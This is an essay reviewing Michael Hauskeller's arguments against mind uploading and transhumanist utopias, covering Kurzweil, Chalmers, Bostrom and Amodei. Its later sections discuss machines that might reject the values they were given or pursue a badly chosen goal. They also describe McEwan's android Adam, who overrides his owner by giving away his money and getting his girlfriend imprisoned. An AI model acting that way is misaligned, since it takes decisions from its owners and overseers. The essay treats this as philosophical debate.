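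Hankins doubts that two readers ever have identical mental contents. A reader who grew up in Dublin will bring different memories to the book than one from Osaka. He adds that Hauskeller has just argued that the same text needn't carry the same meaning, and that this ought to apply here too. The flaw matters because those differences in mental content may be why we count the readers as two people.

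Chalmers gives an example without that flaw, a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers but spared the twin, Chalmers would still die. This supports Hauskeller's general point, which Hankins also accepts, that having the same contents is not enough to make two minds one self.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff would disagree. He thinks an experience is mine only because of its immediacy, the sense that it is happening here and now to me, and that this quality is the same in every experience. On his view, there is only one self, and an upload would have it. Hauskeller answers that everyone else would then be me too, and so would an upload whose mind was nothing like mine. I would already be immortal and have no need to upload. This is a good answer to anyone who promotes uploading, but it doesn't show that Zuboff is wrong. Danaher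 isn't sure that anyone could ever know whether an upload would be the same person.

### Jack and the freezing water

Ray Kurzweil defends uploading with the story of Jack, who starts with cochlear implants, later adds devices that improve his vision and memory, and finally has his whole brain scanned and replaced with electronic circuits. At each earlier stage, his friends recognise the same self-deprecating humour and silly grin. Kurzweil asks why Jack should stop being Jack after the last replacement if he was still Jack after all the others. Kurzweil also thinks it makes no difference whether the changes happen one by one or all at once.

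Hauskeller says that Jack's friends recognise a character, while Jack wants to know whether he will still be there. A man can change his character completely and remain the same subject of experience, and a different self might take his place and still make all his jokes.

Hauskeller then argues against the reasoning from small steps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but small changes add up, and someone who keeps taking grains will eventually have no heap. However, "heap" is vague, and at some stages people can reasonably disagree about whether the remaining sand is one. Hauskeller denies that selves are like this, since "a person either is the same self or they are not". He therefore needs an example with a sharp break, and chooses freezing water.

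Suppose someone starts with a bowl of water at 20 °C and reasons that cooling liquid water by one degree always leaves it liquid. Her rule holds about twenty times in a row, but if she keeps cooling the water after it reaches 0 °C, it will freeze. In the same way, we can't infer from Jack's surviving his first twenty operations that he would survive the next.

But the water example gives us no reason to think that a brain has a similar threshold. We know that water has a freezing point because we have seen ice, and physicists can explain why it forms. If replacing one more part of Jack's brain ended his existence, he would still finish his joke, and we would see no change. The example shows that step-by-step reasoning can fail, but not whether it fails in Jack's case.

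Chalmers puts the case for survival more carefully. Suppose a surgeon gradually replaces Dave's brain, one per cent a month. If Dave is the same person after each month's work as he was before it, then Dave after 100 months is the original Dave, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who denies this must say that in some month the surgeon ended Dave's existence. Chalmers would then divide that month's work into smaller steps, until the sceptic had to say that replacing a single neuron could kill a person. In that case, he says, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us without our knowing it. He also argues that if Dave's consciousness continues unbroken throughout, that is a very strong reason to think that Dave survives.

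Danaher accepts that Hauskeller has refuted the general rule, but thinks that gradual replacement might still preserve a person in some cases. Most cells in the body can be replaced without harm to who we are. He admits that this doesn't seem to be true of all neurons, but says that you would have to believe certain brain cells were somehow magical to think survival impossible.

Hankins thinks we can reject Kurzweil's argument without believing that replacing one particular neuron would end the person. He imagines slowly covering a picture of himself with a picture of his identical evil twin, Retep, one line of pixels at a time. Nobody can see any change, but the result is a picture of Retep. Perhaps there would likewise be less and less of Jack and more and more of somebody else. This is probably a better objection than the one about freezing water, but it is hard to combine with Hauskeller's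 view that a person either is the same self or isn't.

### From "conceivable" to "very likely"

For most of the paper, Hauskeller says only that an upload could conceivably be a different self, but in his conclusion he calls this "not only possible, but indeed very likely". He argues that Jack's earlier operations preserve him through a series of changes, while the last one relies on copying him, and that the self can't be copied because only information can be copied and the self is not information.

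This is a fair objection to Jack's last operation, which is a scan, but it doesn't cover gradual replacement. Hauskeller could reply that each new circuit copies the neuron it replaces, but a memory implant also copies what a piece of brain does, and he allows that Jack may survive getting one. His "very likely" should therefore apply to scanning and copying, not to gradual replacement like Dave's, which takes a surgeon 100 months.

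Chalmers gives a better argument than Hauskeller's against the claim that a person would survive being scanned, though Chalmers doesn't fully accept it. Suppose a machine scans Dave without hurting him. BioDave gets up and goes home, while DigiDave wakes in a computer. We would naturally say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original brain is alive, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could make him Dave. Chalmers thinks the best reply follows Derek Parfit's view that survival doesn't require being one and the same thing, so Dave could survive as both. Chalmers leans towards believing that people would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it himself, though he would happily upload gradually.

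Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, proposes a compromise in which uploading destroys the token person but preserves the type. If a page contains the word "the" twenty times, it has twenty tokens of one type. Similarly, Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives in other copies. Walker concedes most of what Hauskeller says about numerical identity but denies that losing the token must outweigh everything else.

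To show this, he imagines that aliens warn you of a stroke tonight that will ruin your memory and end your career. They can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. He stipulates that the choice is selfish, so that nobody can choose the replica just to spare the family. Most people he asked would save the replica. His poll was informal, though, and most of the people he asked about Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys the traveller and builds a replica on Mars, refused to step in. The stroke case is still a problem for Hauskeller, because it suggests that people care about more than numerical identity. But he could ask who wakes up with the healthy arteries. A person has experiences to lose, unlike *Hamlet*, which loses nothing when a manuscript burns. If somebody else wakes up, a selfish person has given up her life for a stranger's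 good health.

Philosophers tend to agree with Hauskeller's conclusion. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 survey in which about 1,000 philosophers answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Some 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that this would be death, and 27.5 per cent that it would be survival. For a teletransporter, which rebuilds the traveller in flesh, the figures were 40 per cent for death and 35 per cent for survival. Part of the difference may come from doubts about whether a computer could be conscious, though different sets of philosophers answered the two questions.

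The uploading question doesn't distinguish gradual replacement from scanning, the distinction that matters most to Chalmers. He also expects opinion to change, because most people would become convinced that gradual uploading is survival if they saw friends go through it and behave as usual. They would probably be convinced whether or not it was true, so a majority on either side is weak evidence.

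### A self without a body

Hauskeller thinks that even an upload who was the same self would be a "stripped-down, rudimentary" one. He says he is more than his mind, since he still exists when he is unconscious and breathing. He also argues that we love people partly for how they hold a knife or sip their tea. He thinks it would be hard to love a computer program, even a conscious one, and that if we became programs we might not be able to care even for ourselves.

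People have fallen in love by letter, so this may be too pessimistic. It also applies mainly to uploads without bodies. Walker imagines an upload who dances the fandango on robotic legs, and Danaher distinguishes uploads who live in a virtual world from those who act in the ordinary one, perhaps through a replica of the human body.

Hauskeller has a stronger case when he says that brains don't work alone. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of how a fly's central nervous system connects with the rest of its body. The map suggests that local circuits share control of behaviour. An emulation of the brain alone might therefore miss something important, but that is a reason to emulate more of the body too.

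Hauskeller also argues that advocates of uploading share Descartes's belief that the mind is a separate substance from the body, because they think of the mind as a pattern that can move from one body to another. They can reply that a pattern always needs some matter, as a novel needs ink or somebody's memory, whereas Descartes thought the soul needed none.

The accusation of dualism is odder given what Hauskeller says about the brain. He denies that the brain must produce the mind just because brain damage impairs it. He compares this to painting a window black, which stops us seeing through it even though the window never produced our sight. Hankins responds, "Who's sounding dualist now?" If a blow to the head only blocked the mind's view, the victim would keep thinking while unconscious and should know about those thoughts when he came round.

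Hauskeller has a non-dualist position. Following the philosopher Alva Noë, he thinks consciousness belongs to the whole living animal in its surroundings, not to the brain alone. The window analogy represents that view poorly and may even help his opponents, because someone who replaces an old pane with a good new one can still see the garden.

### Agar's wager

People might have to decide whether to upload before anyone had settled these questions. Nicholas Agar treats the decision as a bet, like Pascal's wager. If computers can't be conscious, a woman who uploads herself dies. If they can, she gains a longer and better life, but by then medicine may offer much the same to people who keep their brains. A healthy person would therefore be risking death for a fairly small gain.

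Danaher considers this the most persuasive objection to uploading, though not an overwhelming one, and suggests adding Hauskeller's doubts to it. Hauskeller would only need to show a modest chance that the upload would be somebody else, because even that would give a healthy person a reason to refuse.

Danaher would not bet on surviving as a digital copy, but says he would have nothing to lose if he were going to die anyway. He is right unless life as a program could be worse than death, and Hauskeller doesn't claim that it could.

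## Posthuman and superintelligent futures read as utopias

A person deciding on Agar's wager needs some idea of how good life as an upload would be. Hauskeller thinks that nobody has one, and that transhumanists rely on very old stories instead.

Hauskeller reads visions of a posthuman future as utopias in *Reinventing Cockaigne* (2012), an article in the *Hastings Center Report*. Arguments for radical enhancement need the premise that posthuman life would be wonderful, especially when writers like John Harris call enhancement a moral duty. Nobody has lived a posthuman life, so nobody can support the premise from experience. Hauskeller suggests that readers accept it because they already know such a life from myths of paradise. He admits that some of the philosophical arguments are sophisticated, but thinks that without utopian ideas "they would wither and die".

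### Old paradises and new ones

In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up," Bostrom asks readers to imagine that they have just turned 170 and feel stronger than ever. They enjoy every day, have invented new art forms, and speak a language for thoughts that no present human could have. Hauskeller compares this with the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls are made of sausages, food and drink rain from the sky, nobody falls ill or dies, and people sleep with whomever they like without having to marry.

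Bostrom goes further in his "Letter from Utopia", in which a posthuman writes to the people of today. The posthuman tells them that if the climb from ordinary life to their best moments is eight kilometres, the climb to reach him is a million light years. He says utopians have so much pleasure that they "sprinkle it" in their tea, and he signs the letter "your possible future self".

The letter does sound like Cockaigne, but the birthday passage resembles it less, since Bostrom's 170-year-old has evidently been working hard. Hauskeller notices that knowledge matters much more to transhumanists than it did in the ancient myths, and he turns to the alchemists to explain why.

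Hauskeller's second comparison is with the Greek poet Hesiod's golden race, humans who lived without hard work, grief or miserable old age and later became holy spirits. He says they have reappeared as Ray Kurzweil's "spiritual machines", the uploaded minds of the future, and that the two are "essentially the same". But Hesiod's golden people become spirits only after they die, and uploaders hope to avoid dying.

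Hauskeller's comparison of transhumanism with alchemy is more useful. The alchemists believed that everything in nature strives towards its own perfection. They thought lead strives to become gold as an acorn strives to become an oak, so an alchemist who transmuted lead was only helping it along. Hauskeller finds the same thought in Max More, who says that halting our progress would betray a dynamic inherent in life, and in Bostrom, who compares present humans to children who will grow up and "experience life as it should have been all along".

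Hauskeller has found an assumption in Bostrom's comparison of posthumanity to adulthood, and it can affect the argument. Most people would think a child who stayed seven forever had missed something, so the comparison makes remaining human look like a failure to develop. But we know what adulthood is like because billions of children have reached it, and evolution has no adult stage that humans are supposed to reach. Without the comparison, Bostrom would need to show directly that becoming posthuman would be good for us.

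### Was Nietzsche an ancestor?

Hauskeller's earlier reply to Stefan Sorgner, *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman* (2010), allowed that Nietzsche's overhuman and the transhumanists' posthuman have something in common but argued that they differ in essentials. Transhumanists want more of what most people already value, such as health, happiness and close relationships. Nietzsche despised people who wanted to improve humanity, called John Stuart Mill a blockhead for trying, and described the ruthless Renaissance prince Cesare Borgia as "a kind of overhuman". Nietzsche also thought most people too insignificant to deserve immortality. Hauskeller takes the overhuman to be an exceptional individual who has no use for a better future because he is strong enough to want his whole life again exactly as it was, with all its suffering.

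Sorgner (2010), in *Beyond Humanism*, insists that the overhuman is a stage in evolution. Nietzsche called human beings the link between animals and overhumans, and his disagreement with Darwin was about whether living things strive for survival or for power. Nietzsche expected overhumans to come about mainly through education, but Sorgner thinks education and genetic enhancement have the same structure, because in both, parents decide for a child who can't yet decide for herself.

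The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that people can undo the effects of their upbringing but not those of genetic enhancement. Sorgner answers that some effects of upbringing are also hard to undo, since hardly anyone unlearns how to ride a bicycle, and that doctors have begun to alter the genes of adults. In 2007, surgeons in London used gene therapy on a 23-year-old man with an inherited form of blindness, and his sight improved modestly.

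This is a reasonable answer to Habermas, but it doesn't remove the difference in values. Even if the overhuman is a new species, Cesare Borgia would be a threat to the others in Bostrom's utopia. Hauskeller probably has the stronger argument, but he judges resemblances more strictly here than in *Reinventing Cockaigne*. If differences of purpose separate Nietzsche from transhumanism, they seem to separate Hesiod's dead spirits from it too.

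### What an old dream proves

Bostrom and James Hughes, both transhumanists, admit that these hopes are ancient. Hughes explains in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that people have always hoped to transform human life, and that before the Enlightenment they could express that hope only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practices.

Hauskeller finds the same hope in Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627), where scientists on a remote island revive animals that seem dead, change their size and colour, and mix species to learn what might be done to the human body. He is struck by how closely this resembles present research, and concludes that the ambition came first and kept people looking for the means. That seems right, but the resemblance also shows that some old hopes are eventually fulfilled.

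Hauskeller's better argument is about risk. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), Nicholas Agar set aside the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a serious but uncertain danger is a reason to hold back, arguing that the possible benefits of enhancement were comparable to the "nearly infinite" harms its opponents imagined. Few people would take a pill that improved their memory but had a one in ten chance of killing them. But if the reward were a vastly better life, even a nine in ten chance of death might look acceptable. The calculation then depends on the size of a benefit that nobody has observed. By 2010, Agar had come to accept the precautionary principle.

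More modest aims don't have this problem. A researcher who wants to delay heart disease by ten years can study how life went for people who developed it ten years later than others. There is less evidence of this kind the more a promised life differs from any that people have lived.

Bostrom could reply that he needs only a modest premise. In the birthday essay, he starts from things people already value, such as health and understanding, and argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good. This claim is quite plausible and doesn't depend on Cockaigne. But it leaves open how likely anyone would be to get one of these good lives rather than a bad one, which a person deciding whether to support radical enhancement also needs to know.

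Hauskeller suspects that descriptions of posthuman life are meant as promises rather than forecasts. He draws on John Searle, who distinguishes statements, which we use to say how the world is, from promises and orders, which we use to change it. On Hauskeller's reading, transhumanists promise a marvellous future on condition that we help bring it about, which comes close to ordering us to help. For example, Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, promises readers an "endless summer" of perpetual youth, then asks them to lobby politicians for research money or give to his own foundation. Such an appeal can still be truthful, but donors should ask for the evidence they would want from a forecaster.

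Hauskeller complains that a dazzling future makes the present seem worse than it is, as with Mozart and the posthuman music. He cites Bostrom's fable, which portrays death as a dragon with slime pouring from its jaws. But people can dread death without imagining a utopia, as Tolstoy's Ivan Ilych does.

More rejects the utopian label. He associates utopia with a perfect society that has stopped changing, and prefers "extropia", a society that keeps improving without reaching a final state. (His essay on the philosophy of transhumanism opens an anthology edited by More and Vita-More (2013).) Hauskeller had already answered this sort of objection by quoting H. G. Wells, who said that a modern utopia must be "not static but kinetic". Extropia is a utopia by Wells's definition. Under either name, the claim that life will keep getting better needs as much evidence as the claim that it will one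 day be perfect.

Bostrom has embraced the word "utopia". In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that technology has solved every practical problem and asks what people would do with themselves. They might take up hobbies once machines did all the work, but machines might also keep them fit without exercise or bring up their children better than they could. Bostrom takes this loss of purpose seriously and looks for remedies in pleasure, richer experience and goals that people set themselves.

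This utopia is more troubled than the one in the letter, and it brings Bostrom close to Hauskeller's recent work on meaning. But Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that the transition has gone well, so he doesn't supply the missing evidence.

### Stories about human nature

In *Mythologies of Transhumanism* (2016), Hauskeller extends this approach from paradise to human nature. He argues that the cases for self-design, immortality, an end to all suffering and greater autonomy each depend on whether we believe a larger story about what people are and what gives their lives meaning. He also discusses the enhancement project in mainstream culture and proposals for enhancing animals.

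One such story, which already appears in *Reinventing Cockaigne*, is that human beings by nature surpass themselves. Hauskeller traces this idea back to the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola. Savulescu and his co-authors express it in a paper defending performance-enhancing drugs in sport: "To choose to be better is to be human." Hauskeller points out the paradox that, on this view, being human means becoming more than human. He also objects that treating posthumanity as our natural destination leaves us no reason to ask whether we want to go there.

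Some transhumanists, such as Gregory Stock, think we will become posthuman whether we like it or not. But Bostrom's posthuman signs himself a "possible" future self and pleads with readers to bring him into existence, which would be pointless if his existence were inevitable. Hauskeller combines the two attitudes into a single transhumanist outlook, though an objection to Stock's determinism does not apply to Bostrom's plea.

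Another story is about freedom. Hauskeller calls complete control over one's own nature "the ultimate utopia". He says that transhumanists have come to see the body as an external restraint, but that having a body is what makes someone a person with any freedom at all. This philosophical objection doesn't depend on the comparison with Cockaigne.

Critics of transhumanism also draw on stories. On his University of Liverpool profile, Hauskeller observes that supporters of radical life extension seem to think life is meaningless as long as we have to die, while opponents tend to think it would be meaningless if we didn't. His own picture of humans as creatures who live only for a day comes from ancient Greece, as does Hesiod's golden race, so if mythical origins made a view less credible, they would count against his view as well as the transhumanists'.

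### Hauskeller on thinking machines

Many of the hopes that Hauskeller examined in 2012 now depend on superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. In *Reinventing Cockaigne* he mentions Kurzweil's prediction of a sudden transformation of human capability in 2045, but he doesn't discuss whether machines could surpass people or what might happen if they did. He has since written about thinking machines, and he is much gloomier about them than the utopians.

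Hauskeller (2017), in *Automatic Sweethearts for Transhumanists*, asks whether a robot that did everything a human lover does would be as satisfying. He defines a person as a being that is aware of itself and to whom it matters what happens, especially to itself. A robot that only behaved like a person would be a "pseudo-person". The definition resembles his account of existential vulnerability, but it doesn't limit what a machine could do, so a pseudo-person might still be better at chess or chemistry than any human.

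Hauskeller turns to the dangers in "What Is it Like to be a Bot?", a chapter in *Minding the Future* (2021), a collection about AI and science fiction edited by Dainton, Slocombe and Tanyi. He doubts that anyone will build a conscious machine but can't rule it out. He thinks existing AI is intelligent only in the sense that plastic flowers are flowers. His example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players but will never decide that Go is boring and try something else. The example is dated, since general-purpose models now move between very different tasks, though Hauskeller could answer that people still assign most of those tasks.

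Hauskeller thinks real intelligence includes deciding what matters. In his view, human values grow out of having a human body and human emotions, and a machine's existence would be so unlike ours that we have no reason to expect it to share them. He therefore considers a truly intelligent machine an incalculable risk. Under one of the Asilomar principles, a widely cited set of guidelines for AI, designers should ensure that highly autonomous systems have goals that match human values. Hauskeller says this "demands the impossible", because a being that can think for itself can always come to reject the values it started with.

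Hauskeller cites Bostrom as an ally on this subject. Both think that a machine could be extremely intelligent without caring about what people care about, but they disagree about why that is dangerous. Hauskeller fears a machine that reconsiders the goals people gave it, while Bostrom worries at least as much about one that relentlessly pursues a badly chosen goal. Hauskeller's definition of intelligence makes the second machine easy to overlook, because he wouldn't call a machine truly intelligent if it never questioned its goal. Such a machine could still perform well enough to be superintelligent in the usual sense, and it could do great harm.

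Hauskeller uses Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* to consider the objection that a machine could learn its values from us. In the novel, an android called Adam has a built-in desire to do right and quickly absorbs human knowledge. He gives all his owner's money to good causes and makes sure that the owner's girlfriend goes to prison for framing a rapist. The trouble is that Adam takes morality more seriously than people do. Hauskeller argues that human morality involves compromise and white lies, which are hard to write down as rules. But McEwan decided how Adam would behave, so the novel can show that a danger is conceivable but not that it is likely.

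Hauskeller also cites Philip K. Dick, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and acknowledges that he is using fiction to support his claim. This fits awkwardly with *Reinventing Cockaigne*. People told stories about dangerous artificial servants long before computers existed, so if the age of a dream is a reason to suspect it, the same applies to these fears. It would be fairer to ask for evidence in both cases.

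Hauskeller directs the chapter's argument at machines, but it also suggests an objection to "Letter from Utopia". If radically different experience leads to radically different values, a being as far above us as the letter's narrator claims to be might not want what we want. The narrator tempts us with pleasure, love and understanding because Bostrom, who wrote the letter, is human.

### Promises about AI today

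In *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024), Kurzweil still expects people to merge with their machines. Hauskeller's critique bears directly on this hope, because anyone who wants to live on in that way needs the merged mind to be her own and the life to be worth having. But a superintelligence could exist without meeting either condition, so doubts about whether a person would survive the merger are no reason to think that such machines are impossible.

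People who run AI companies often have more specific hopes. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has suggested that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development, global peace, and work and meaning. He looks back on that forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* and explains that he felt it was important to give people "something inspiring to fight for". This fits Hauskeller's account well, because Amodei offers a picture of the future partly as a reason to act. His list also resembles a forecast Hauskeller quotes from a 2002 report for the US government, that converging technologies would bring "world peace" and a "golden age of prosperity".

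But Hauskeller's main charge, that hopeful visions of the future hide its dangers, doesn't fit this essay. Amodei wrote it to map the risks of AI, and he says people must face them "without illusions". His hopes for biology are also easier to check than a million light years of bliss, since doctors can count how many patients recover.

The title is more vulnerable. Amodei calls the present a "rite of passage", a metaphor close to Bostrom's growing up. The metaphor allows for disaster, since adolescence can go badly, but adolescents can't choose to remain children. A reader who accepts it may ask how to get through the development of powerful AI without first asking whether to go ahead. Amodei may have good reasons for thinking that nobody can stop it, but they would have to come from facts about companies and governments rather than from the comparison with adolescence.

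Other researchers complain that there is too little utopian thinking. In July 2025 David Duvenaud and his colleagues held a workshop on life after artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that there is "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He hoped the meeting would make more people realise this, but worried it would give the impression that experts were "calmly handling the situation".
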